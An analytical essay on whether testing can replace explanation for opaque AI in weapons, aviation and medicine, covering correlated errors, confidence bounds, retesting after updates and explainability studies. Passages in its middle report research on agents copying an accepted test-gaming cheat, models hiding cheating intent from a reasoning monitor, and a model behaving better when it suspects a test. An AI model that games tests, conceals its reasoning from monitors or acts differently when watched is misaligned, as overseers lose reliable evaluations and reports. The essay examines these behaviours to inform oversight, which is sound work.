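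Once a company finds a repair that works, it can install it in every vehicle within days, whereas an air force has to teach the same lesson to each pilot, and some will forget it. Boothby's point is therefore a good reason to expect that faults in opaque machines will be diagnosed more slowly and with less certainty, but it doesn't show that these machines will repeat their mistakes more often than people do. How often they repeat them depends on the machine and can be measured.

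### A thousand pilots or a thousand copies

Copying a model spreads its faults as quickly as its repairs. Suppose 1,000 pilots all meet the same confusing situation, and each independently has a 1% chance of misjudging it. About 10 will get it wrong. If 1,000 aircraft instead run the same model, receive the same information and respond identically, and the model also has a 1% chance of misjudging the situation, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 get it wrong together.

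| | 1,000 independent pilots | 1,000 identical aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no errors | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 20 errors | 0.15% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 err | practically zero | 1% |

The averages are equal, so baselining would give the pilots and the aircraft the same score. Which is better depends on how the harm grows with the number of mistakes. An air force that could survive the loss of 20 aircraft but not of 1,000 should prefer the pilots. If it used the identical aircraft in 100 different situations of this kind, the chance that the whole fleet would fail in at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The identical aircraft are better if a single mistake would be disastrous, such as shooting down an aircraft from a nuclear-armed neutral country, because the chance of such a mistake is 1% with them, while at least one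 is almost certain with 1,000 independent pilots.

Real pilots' errors are somewhat correlated, because the pilots have read the same manuals and heard the same warnings about the enemy. Even a small correlation makes the total number of errors much more variable. For 1,000 independent pilots, the standard deviation, which measures how far the number of errors typically strays from 10, is about 3. If the correlation between any two pilots' errors is 0.05, it rises to about 22. For identical aircraft it is nearly 100. It would be slightly lower for real aircraft, because each one views the scene from its own angle.

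Copies of a model are also poor at checking each other. If two independent pilots each miss a danger 1% of the time, both miss it only 0.01% of the time. A second copy of the same model adds almost no protection, because it tends to miss the same dangers as the first. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in loan and job applications. When many firms use one model, an applicant who is turned down gains much less from trying elsewhere than the model's error rate would suggest.

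Buying models from several suppliers solves only part of the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models agree with each other more than with the truth, and that this is worse for larger models. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies erred together more than two weak models from the same company. A model could therefore do better in every individual test while making a combined failure more likely. The paper compares this danger to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs that followed similar rules briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value.

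Variety can also lead to more deaths if the alternatives are worse. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds that using several algorithms is better for gathering information, provided that the single algorithm is no better than each of the others. Suppose the air force gives half its aircraft a second model that errs 3% of the time, independently of the first. The chance that the whole fleet fails falls from 1% to 0.03%, but the average number of errors doubles from 10 to 20, and the chance that at least half the fleet fails rises from 1% to about 4%. This trade might be sensible for a force that defends a country against a surprise attack but bad for ambulances.

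Lohn notes that identical copies are easier to test thoroughly than human operators, which partly makes up for the danger that they will all fail in the same way. The variety among human operators protects against a failure of the whole fleet, but it also makes testing every one of them in depth too slow and expensive. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1%, testers need 299 trials in a row without an error. Those 299 trials would cover a whole fleet running one model, while testing 1,000 pilots to the same standard would take 299,000. An air force that uses copies can therefore know their error rate much more precisely than its pilots', as long as the trials resemble the situations the aircraft will really meet. It has good reason to do this extra testing, because a fault missed in the model affects every aircraft, whereas a fault that a check ride misses in one pilot affects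 only one.

### Soldiers, machines and the laws of war

Trabucco and Heller complain that lawyers who argue about autonomous weapons examine the limits of machines closely but hardly consider those of soldiers. Their paper concentrates on distinction, the legal rule that attackers must tell military targets from civilians, and breaks it into smaller tasks. To spare a civilian truck carrying building supplies, for example, an attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it is not loaded with ammunition.

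Soldiers can fail at each of these steps. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost. Heat, noise and lack of sleep make people worse at soldiers' tasks, and the threat of harm narrows their attention. Soldiers who expect to meet the enemy are more likely to take an unknown vehicle for an enemy one. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns too. People also get angry and want revenge. Black reminded the Lords that a small number of soldiers commit war crimes, including rape.

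A machine does not get tired or hate anyone, and its sensors can be far better than human eyes. Trabucco and Heller conclude that in at least some combat situations autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law better than soldiers do. They describe their own analysis as impressionistic, and their figures do not allow a direct comparison between soldiers and machines. The 27 vehicles are a large share of American losses partly because the Iraqis destroyed so few, and the figure does not measure how often gunners identified a vehicle correctly. For machines, they cite a security scanner that identifies weapons with nearly 95% accuracy as people walk through a doorway, which is much easier than identifying a sickle from the air.

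They also claim that a machine would not mistake a vehicle for an enemy one merely because it expected to find the enemy. This is doubtful because, as Stadelmann explains, a trained model gives the answer that its training data make most likely. If nearly all the trucks in those data were military, the model may label a civilian truck as military for much the same reason as a nervous gunner, though its error does not depend on fear. Engineers can reduce this bias by adding pictures of civilian trucks, which is probably easier than ridding a gunner of fear, but they have to look for the bias first.

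Trabucco and Heller think machines are furthest behind in judgement. They reject the claim that a machine could never recognise surrender, since it needs only to detect a clear sign such as a white flag or raised hands. The men around the campfires had given no such sign. For cases that are too hard, Trabucco and Heller propose letting a weapon attack only unquestionably lawful targets. This would work quite well for a missile battery in the desert, but not for a tank whose crew has surrendered, because the weapon would still recognise the tank as a target.

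Soldiers sometimes show mercy in such cases, and Baroness Hodgson told the 25 May hearing that she could not see how anyone would put empathy into a machine. Nobody knows how often mercy saves lives, because armies investigate some of the shots their soldiers fire but almost none of their decisions not to fire. The same gap would distort baselining if testers drew their scenarios only from recorded attacks, because they would count the mistakes a machine avoids but not the people a soldier would have spared.

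## What is a passed test worth if behaviour can change?

If a model completes 299 trials without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. Anyone who would accept testing in place of explanation relies on figures like this. The calculation behind them assumes that the model will keep meeting the same kinds of situation and responding to them in the same way.

### Three divided by the number of trials

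Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability *p*, and one trial has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want to know how high *p* could still be after a clean run. By convention, they rule out any failure rate so high that a system with that rate would have passed less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is therefore the solution of

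(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact 95% upper confidence limit after *n* such trials as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 0.99% for 300 trials.

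Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that a drug may still cause a side effect that did not appear in a trial. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 500, which would mean 2,000 cases among a million patients. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of a drone's 300 clean trials took place in snow, its failure rate in snow could be nearly 10%.

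A single failure makes the test much longer. To show that the failure rate is below 1% with one failure allowed, testers need 473 trials. But with safety-critical software they usually cannot continue the test after a failure, because developers have to find and remove the fault. The repaired program is a new one, and the repair may have introduced another fault. Littlewood and Wright studied how long the next failure-free run should be.

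"95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of 1% would pass the test about one time in twenty. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the system is good enough. If a manufacturer submitted 20 versions that all failed 1% of the time, about one would pass. A buyer should therefore ask how many versions the manufacturer submitted, as well as whether this one passed.

### One failure in a billion hours

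Aviation shows how far testing falls short when a failure would kill hundreds of people. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants each type of failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators wanted faults in aircraft systems to cause less than one accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 possible faults that could cause an accident, so each fault was allowed a hundredth of that rate.

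By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets this target. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. It calculates that testers running 10,000 copies day and night would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

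Butler and Finelli, of NASA, thought that cost would rarely allow testing more than ten copies of the software. Developers can now run thousands of copies in simulators, often faster than real time, which makes billions of simulated hours conceivable. But those hours only measure how the software performs in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out a kind of icing that confuses a sensor, no amount of simulated testing will show how the software handles it.

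Engineers reach the billion-hour target for hardware mostly by combining parts. Suppose an aircraft has three computers, any one of which can fly it, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testers can check one computer's failure rate with about 3,000 hours of failure-free running. Butler and Finelli doubted that separately written programs fail independently. There is similar reason to doubt that neural networks do, given the evidence that capable AI models tend to make the same mistakes.

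The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex software. Manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", in which engineers write down everything the software must do, check that the list is complete, and verify that the design meets it. This is very hard to do for a neural network trained on pictures of trucks because its developers could not define a truck. Igor Cherepinsky, who ran Sikorsky's work on automated helicopters, said in Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* in 2017, "Machine learning cannot be verified and certified." His team wanted its helicopter's software to fail only once in a billion flight hours, so it used conventional programs.

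Most proposed uses of opaque systems need much less evidence. If people misread 3% of scans, a few thousand test scans can show whether a machine does better. Tests still cannot rule out rare disasters. Even if Waymo's 271 million driverless miles had included no crashes of a certain kind, they would show only that such crashes happen less than about once in 90 million miles, and only if every version of the software had been equally safe. Testing can therefore replace explanation for common errors, but for rare catastrophic ones an operator also needs protection that works when the opaque system fails, such as a simple mechanical limit or a second system of a different kind.

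### Tyres on tanks

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble a random sample of the situations the system will later face, but an enemy has every reason to create situations the trials did not cover. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise them as military targets, and the weapon's owners respond by updating its software. McKee and Colclough write that such updates may have to reach troops within hours, and that Russia and Ukraine already adapt to each other's inventions in this way.

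Suppose the original weapon encountered 300 civilian vehicles in its tests and attacked none of them. Its developers then retrain it with pictures of tanks covered in tyres. The new version finds these tanks again, but it may have learned to treat tyres as a sign of a tank. If so, it could attack a lorry taking old tyres to a dump. The original 300 trials are not direct evidence about the new version, and repeating them could reveal the fault only if some of the vehicles were carrying tyres.

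The enemy's trick made the weapon miss tanks, which endangered the army that owned it. The repair may move some of that danger to civilians. An army in a hurry will notice quickly whether the update finds tanks, but it may not notice for weeks that the update also mistakes lorries for tanks. Running 300 recorded videos through the new version takes little time, but thinking of the tyre lorry and getting footage of one takes much longer.

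Under US Army rules, a weapon needs a new legal opinion if soldiers modify it in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects. The tyre update does not change the intended use, since the weapon still attacks tanks. Nobody can tell from the network's weights whether the update has changed the effects. The army would have to test the new version to find out whether its rules require a new legal opinion.

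McKee and Colclough think the central office that issues these opinions cannot keep pace with changes at the front. They suggest letting lawyers in fighting units do the initial review, or having headquarters approve a basic system once and leave modifications to the regional command. They also propose a central board that could put urgent cases first, perhaps using AI to help sort them. Local review would be faster, and a lawyer near the front may know more about what the enemy is doing. But that lawyer works beside a commander who wants the update quickly, and is unlikely to have engineers who can test it.

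### Weapons that learn

Testers know to retest a system after an update, but a weapon that learns in the field could change during a mission. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, argues that certification covers stated conditions at one point in time and may mean less as the weapon learns. Areej adds that an enemy could use camouflage or electronic deception to distort what the weapon learns from. Deception causes errors in a fixed model only while it lasts, but a model that learns from it could keep making them afterwards.

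Areej's examples are drones in Ukraine that reportedly attacked without a human operator, and she acknowledges that none of them was adapting to battlefield data. For weapons, then, the problem still lies mostly in the future. An earlier article in The Strategist, *Modernising defence must respect international humanitarian law*, went further and warned that learning could make a weapon's previous review redundant. That seems too strong as a general claim. Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, observes that people often overstate this concern, since altering individual weights need not change a system's behaviour much. But he accepts in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2025) that gradual changes make it hard to say when a new review is due.

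Some lawyers would settle this by separating learning that refines existing behaviour from learning that adds new behaviour. A weapon that finds and shoots at vehicles might learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving one, which makes it better at what reviewers approved. If it learned to fire at vehicles closer to civilians than the reviewers had assumed, it would need a new review, even if it destroyed more targets as a result. On this view, learning counts as refinement only if it does not raise the risk of unlawful harm.

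The distinction is sensible, but opacity makes it difficult to apply. Even the better aim could put civilians at greater risk, because a shot that used to miss behind a moving vehicle may now miss in front of it, where there might be a crowded junction. Someone has to measure whether that risk has risen, which takes most of the work that a new review would.

Reviewers could also approve in advance everything the weapon might plausibly learn before its next check. This works only if something limits how much the weapon can learn in that time. Testing becomes very expensive if each weapon learns separately, because one set of 299 trials no longer covers the whole fleet. A fleet of 500 drones would need 149,500 trials.

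### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

An AI system can also behave very differently without any change to its weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether AI agents pick up cheating from other agents. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if its code produced the wrong answer.

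In some conditions, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check had labelled each piece "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it failed. The table gives results from several experiments, all using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contained only honest work | 4% |
| Record contained an accepted cheat | 94% |
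| Record noted that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| AI reviewer had judged the cheat, and almost always rejected it | 34% |

A tester who examined this model alone would have correctly reported that it usually follows the rule when working alone, but that result would have been a poor guide to its behaviour in a team. Even rejecting the cheat did not solve the problem, perhaps because the record still showed the next agent how to do it. Vaid gives two explanations, that the label works as permission and that the code supplies a method, and the results suggest that both matter.

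One cheat could also spread without being marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one early warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

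Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. This suggests that operators could undo much of the change by starting a new conversation, which takes far less effort than retraining, though they would lose any useful information in the old one.

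These experiments all used programming problems with one impossible test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of the 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test each time. By the rule of three, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 3.5%. That limit should probably be a little higher, because the cases were repeated attempts at a small set of problems and so were not fully independent.

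### Recognising the test

Differences between a test and real use can change behaviour. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would only have given a more precise estimate of how little the cars polluted during tests.

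Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, but a language model may learn during training to act differently when it is tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. Testers therefore cannot assume that a test and real use look the same to the model, although such remarks do not prove that it would have behaved worse if it had not suspected a test.

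Punishing bad behaviour in training may not help if it mainly teaches a model to hide that behaviour. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models when a monitor found evidence of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing that they intended to. In related 2026 work, models learned to conceal their reasoning even though researchers had penalised only their final actions, and the concealment carried over to new tasks.

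Testers can make tests more like ordinary work, for instance by using real requests with the personal details removed. They can also compare test results with a random sample of what the system does in use. If the system breaks a rule in 1% of tests but 5% of sampled cases, the tests were misleading, even if nobody can explain why.

### Don't people change too?

People also behave better when an examiner is watching. Drivers slow down for speed cameras. Psychologists have found that people break rules more often after seeing signs that others have done so, which is why Vaid expected something similar of AI agents. Pilots grow older, forget procedures and pick up bad habits from colleagues. Airlines test them again at regular intervals rather than banning them, and a pilot who moves to a different type of airliner has to qualify on it first.

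This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the mere possibility of change rules a system out. But it supports rechecking, and how often depends on how fast the person or machine can change. A pilot who passed a check in March is almost certainly much the same pilot in April. A supplier might have replaced a language model twice by then, and an agent with a shared record might change its behaviour within an hour.

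When developers retrain a neural network, the new training may overwrite old skills, so testers have to recheck those too. A pilot who learns to fly a new airliner, by contrast, does not usually forget the basics of flying, so the examiner can concentrate on what is new.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest way for an army to keep test results relevant is to freeze the model, forbidding any change to its weights after approval. But the enemy can still adapt. If the army froze its weapon before the enemy put tyres on the tanks, the weapon would keep missing those tanks. For this reason, the Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* treats the ability to update models between missions as a design requirement. A frozen agent can also pick up a cheat from a shared record, so the army would have to control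 what enters the agent's memory too.

Bounded learning is a compromise in which developers might let a drone improve its route or aim while a separate, ordinary program prevents it from firing outside a marked area or after a certain time. Engineers can read and test that program even if they cannot read the network. However, the limits also rule out any improvement beyond them, including some that would have protected civilians. The method also works only for limits that someone can write as a rule. It is easy to write a rule that keeps a drone within set coordinates, but a rule against attacking civilians would require the program to recognise them, which is the problem that led developers to use a neural network in the first place.

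Retesting after every update takes time and test material, and each retest is another chance for an unreliable system to pass by luck. Suppose a supplier releases 12 updates in a year, each with a failure rate of 1%, and an army puts each through 299 new trials. Each update has about a 5% chance of completing its trials without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If the army reuses the same 299 trials, developers may gradually fit their model to them, perhaps without intending to, so someone has to keep producing tests that the developers have not seen.

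The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical AI get some changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what results the new version must achieve and what harm the changes could do. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again. For example, a company that sells software for reading breast X-rays might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner.

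Such plans save time later but require more work at the start, when regulators have to decide which tests will be adequate for a model that does not exist yet. They are also useful only for changes somebody can foresee. A company knows that hospitals will buy new scanners, but an army may not know that the enemy will use tyres. The army could still agree a plan for a general type of change, such as retraining a weapon to recognise disguised vehicles that it already has permission to attack. The plan could require new trials with civilian vehicles that share whatever feature the disguise uses. This would give the local lawyers in McKee and Colclough's proposal a fixed standard to apply when a commander presses for the update.

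None of these measures deals with a fault that was present from the start. Kwik imagines drones that pass extensive tests and then kill several civilians because a pattern in the local clothing, seen from a certain angle, makes the software misidentify people. The fault is now known, but the software has not changed. Freezing it would not have prevented the deaths, and a rule requiring a new review after each modification would not apply.

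Kwik therefore proposes "iterative assessment", in which an army treats every approval as provisional. It collects evidence of harm to civilians after each operation, shares it between units, and revises the approval when a pattern of harm appears. Commanders do not have to wait for engineers to find the cause. They might stop using the drones, or use them only where no local civilians are present. Kwik would not let them carry on after checking only that nobody nearby is wearing the suspicious pattern, because at that stage the pattern is a guess at the cause.

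A hypothetical example shows why sharing error reports matters. Suppose the drones misidentify one civilian in 1,000 they see. Such a drone would get through 299 trials without an error about 74% of the time. Now suppose 25 platoons have four drones each, and each drone sees 20 civilians a day. The drones would together make about two errors a day, so headquarters would have ten reports by the fifth day. A single platoon would take about four months to see ten errors, and its commander could easily dismiss the first one or two as bad luck.

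This system needs people to investigate strikes, communications that work in a war, and drones that record what their sensors detected and how they classified it. Kwik acknowledges that the burden may be too great for poorer states, and that tracking harm to civilians can take aircraft and staff away from other tasks. Even rich armies may not track this harm well. Kwik cites research on the United States that found assessments after strikes are often slow and incomplete, and concentrate on whether the attack achieved its aim.

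Iterative assessment also cannot protect the first victims, since assessors discover the fault from what happens to those victims. An army can reduce their number by starting small. If it deployed only one platoon's four drones for the first month, it would expect two or three misidentifications instead of 60. But it would have to fight that month without the other 96 drones, and two or three errors might not convince anyone that the drones had a fault.

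## Do explanations lead to better decisions?

People who want AI systems to explain themselves hope to find faults before anyone is harmed. In a well-known medical case, researchers did.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a neural network made the best predictions. On one set of records, the network scored 0.86 on the scale used earlier for the sepsis model, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors, scored 0.77.

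Another program, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that recommended treating them at home would have taken away the care that had lowered their risk.

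More testing on the same records would not have exposed this, because the asthma patients in the test set had received intensive care too. Learning the rule would even have slightly improved a model's score. A clinical trial, which London would ask for, might have exposed it, but possibly only after some patients had died at home.

The researchers chose logistic regression for the planned trial. They knew how to correct the network's treatment of asthma, but they did not know what else it had learned. It might have rated pregnant women as low risk for the same reason. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) reports that a newer readable model later revealed two more such patterns in the data, both of which the rule-writing program had missed. Patients with heart disease or a history of chest pain seemed less likely to die, presumably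 because they too got care sooner.

This is the best argument for readable models, but nobody explained the neural network itself. The researchers inferred its fault from a different model, and they needed doctors to recognize that the rule was dangerous. Doctors might have approved a false pattern that matched what they already believed. Caruana also points out that the asthma rule is wrong only for some purposes. An insurer estimating how many of its customers will die would want to keep it.

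### Heatmaps and feature scores

The most common explanations of an opaque model estimate how much each part of the input affected the output. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes a popular method called LIME, which alters parts of the input and records how the output changes. Given a photograph from the drone's camera, LIME would hide different patches, record the network's confidence each time that the photograph shows a truck, and fit a simple formula that gives each patch a weight.

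Puscas notes that LIME is sometimes unreliable, and a small example shows one reason. Suppose the network answers "truck" whenever it detects either wheels or a dirt road. The method tries all four combinations of showing and hiding the two, and the formula that fits best is

score = 0.25 + 0.5 × wheels + 0.5 × road,

where each feature counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is hidden. An operator would learn that wheels and road matter equally, which sounds sensible for a picture of a truck on a road. The operator would not learn that the network labels every empty dirt road a truck.

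Some methods calculate how much a tiny change to each pixel of an image would alter the result, then produce a heatmap that highlights the most influential parts. The heatmap shows which parts mattered but not how the network used them. In an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, which Wood retells, one heatmap shows the evidence that a picture contains a Siberian husky, and another shows the evidence that the same picture contains a transverse flute. The two maps look almost the same, but someone who saw only the husky map would probably find it reassuring.

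Some heatmaps have a worse problem, which is that they don't show what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, which destroyed everything the networks had learned. Several methods still produced much the same maps, mostly outlines of the objects in the picture. Other methods passed this test, so a buyer should ask which one a product uses.

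### Rudin's alternative

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would rather do without explanations of black box models. An explanation that matched the model in every case would make the model unnecessary, while any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and nobody knows when. Rudin therefore wants developers to build models that people can understand from the start, and calls it a myth that such models are necessarily less accurate.

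The newer pneumonia model supports this view. It has the form

g(risk) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one fact about the patient, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. The function g puts the total on a suitable scale. The model used 46 facts and 10 pairs, so a doctor can see the whole model in 56 graphs. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. It scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque methods. The neural network from the 1990s had scored about 0.86 on these records.

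Doctors can also repair this model by removing the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana advises keeping asthma in the training data and correcting the model afterwards. If developers deleted asthma from the records, the model could learn part of the same pattern from another entry, such as wheezing.

In a similar example from criminal justice, Rudin compares COMPAS, the proprietary system used in Eric Loomis's case, with a short set of rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences. The rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, and a defendant could check them on one sheet of paper.

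In both examples, people had already organized the data into a table with meaningful columns. A drone's video is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel means "wheel". Rudin's group has built image classifiers that support their answers by showing similar parts of training pictures, such as another bird's beak. A user can inspect the comparison, but a neural network still determines what counts as similar. Nobody has built a readable model that writes software or answers open-ended questions as well as today's large language models.

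Rudin's argument is therefore very strong against an opaque risk score and weak against an opaque chatbot. It conflicts with London's less than it first appears. London objects to choosing a simpler model that makes more mistakes, and on the pneumonia records the readable model made no more mistakes than the opaque one. But nobody had developed that readable model in the 1990s, when choosing a model people could read meant accepting worse predictions.

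### Does a model's written reasoning show how it decided?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers take it as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Nisbett and Wilson's students mentioned the word pairs that had influenced them even less often.

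Later that year METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showed that this result depended on how easy the hints were. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. When METR made the hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, the written reasoning nearly always showed it doing so. Written reasoning therefore seems to be better evidence about a long plan than about a snap judgement, and so more useful for supervising an agent that takes many steps than for finding out why a model thought a face looked suspicious.

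Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative, as the experiments on punishing models for cheating showed. A developer who wants to rely on that reasoning has to avoid training the model to make it look good.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what a network computes by studying its internal parts. They look for patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a number. Then they strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the output changes as expected. This tests whether the pattern affects the output, which a written explanation cannot do.

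In 2025 Anthropic used the approach to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, rather than the method it had used.

These methods were still far from everyday use. In the same research, they gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and analysing even a few dozen words could take hours. Later in 2025 Anthropic planted concepts in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.1 and asked the model whether it noticed anything. It detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. A model can therefore describe its own workings accurately, but not consistently enough for a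 supervisor to depend on its reports.

Developers can already use such methods before release. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes wrote that it was being tested. Researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to that suspicion, and in some cases the model then behaved worse. This suggested that the suspicion had improved its behavior in some safety tests, which the ordinary scores did not show.

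### A biased model and 457 clinicians

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe and asked them whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

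In some cases the clinicians also saw the predictions of an ordinary AI model, and in others those of a deliberately biased one. One biased model diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose about half the clinicians to see heatmaps as well.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
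| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps could have revealed the models' bias, because some of them highlighted bone instead of lung. But most of the drop in accuracy remained, and the small improvement with heatmaps could easily be due to chance. *An Exploratory Study*, a later paper on AI and urological images, mentions this drop and recommends testing every model on separate groups of patients. Such a test would find a bias against people over 80 without relying on a busy doctor to notice it in a heatmap.

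Another experiment, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, tested 35 neurosurgeons on 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The additional gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. Practice may explain part of the overall improvement, because the three conditions came one after another. The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

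Heatmaps produced better results in *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024), in which factory workers looked for defects in products and radiologists looked for lung lesions. Adding heatmaps to the AI's scores raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points among the workers and 4.7 among the radiologists.

The difference may be due to what people had to do with the map. A factory worker whose map highlights a corner of the product can check that corner for a scratch. The clinicians with the biased model had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant, conclude that the model was unreliable, and set its diagnosis aside. No experiment has compared these two uses directly, so this is only a guess.

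### Explanations that people like

People often say they value explanations, but this is poor evidence that the explanations help. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a small study of software that recommends changes to nurses' shifts, participants welcomed the explanations but accepted about as many recommendations as before and felt no more confident. Eye tracking showed that the explanations drew their attention away from the shift plan, which they needed to check the advice. The paper compares this to earlier research in which even an empty reason made people more compliant.

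Better use of AI advice does not necessarily mean that people are better at judging it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measures how often people follow correct AI advice and reject incorrect advice. Written explanations raised this figure by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the experiment found no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

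Both results can be true. Suppose the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. People then make 4 more correct decisions when the AI is right and 1 fewer when it is wrong, so their accuracy rises by 3 points even though they are no better at judging when to follow it. If the AI were right in only 40 cases, the same explanations would lower their accuracy by 1 point. An army could therefore find that explanations helped in tests with an accurate system, and later that they did harm once the enemy had learned to fool the system.

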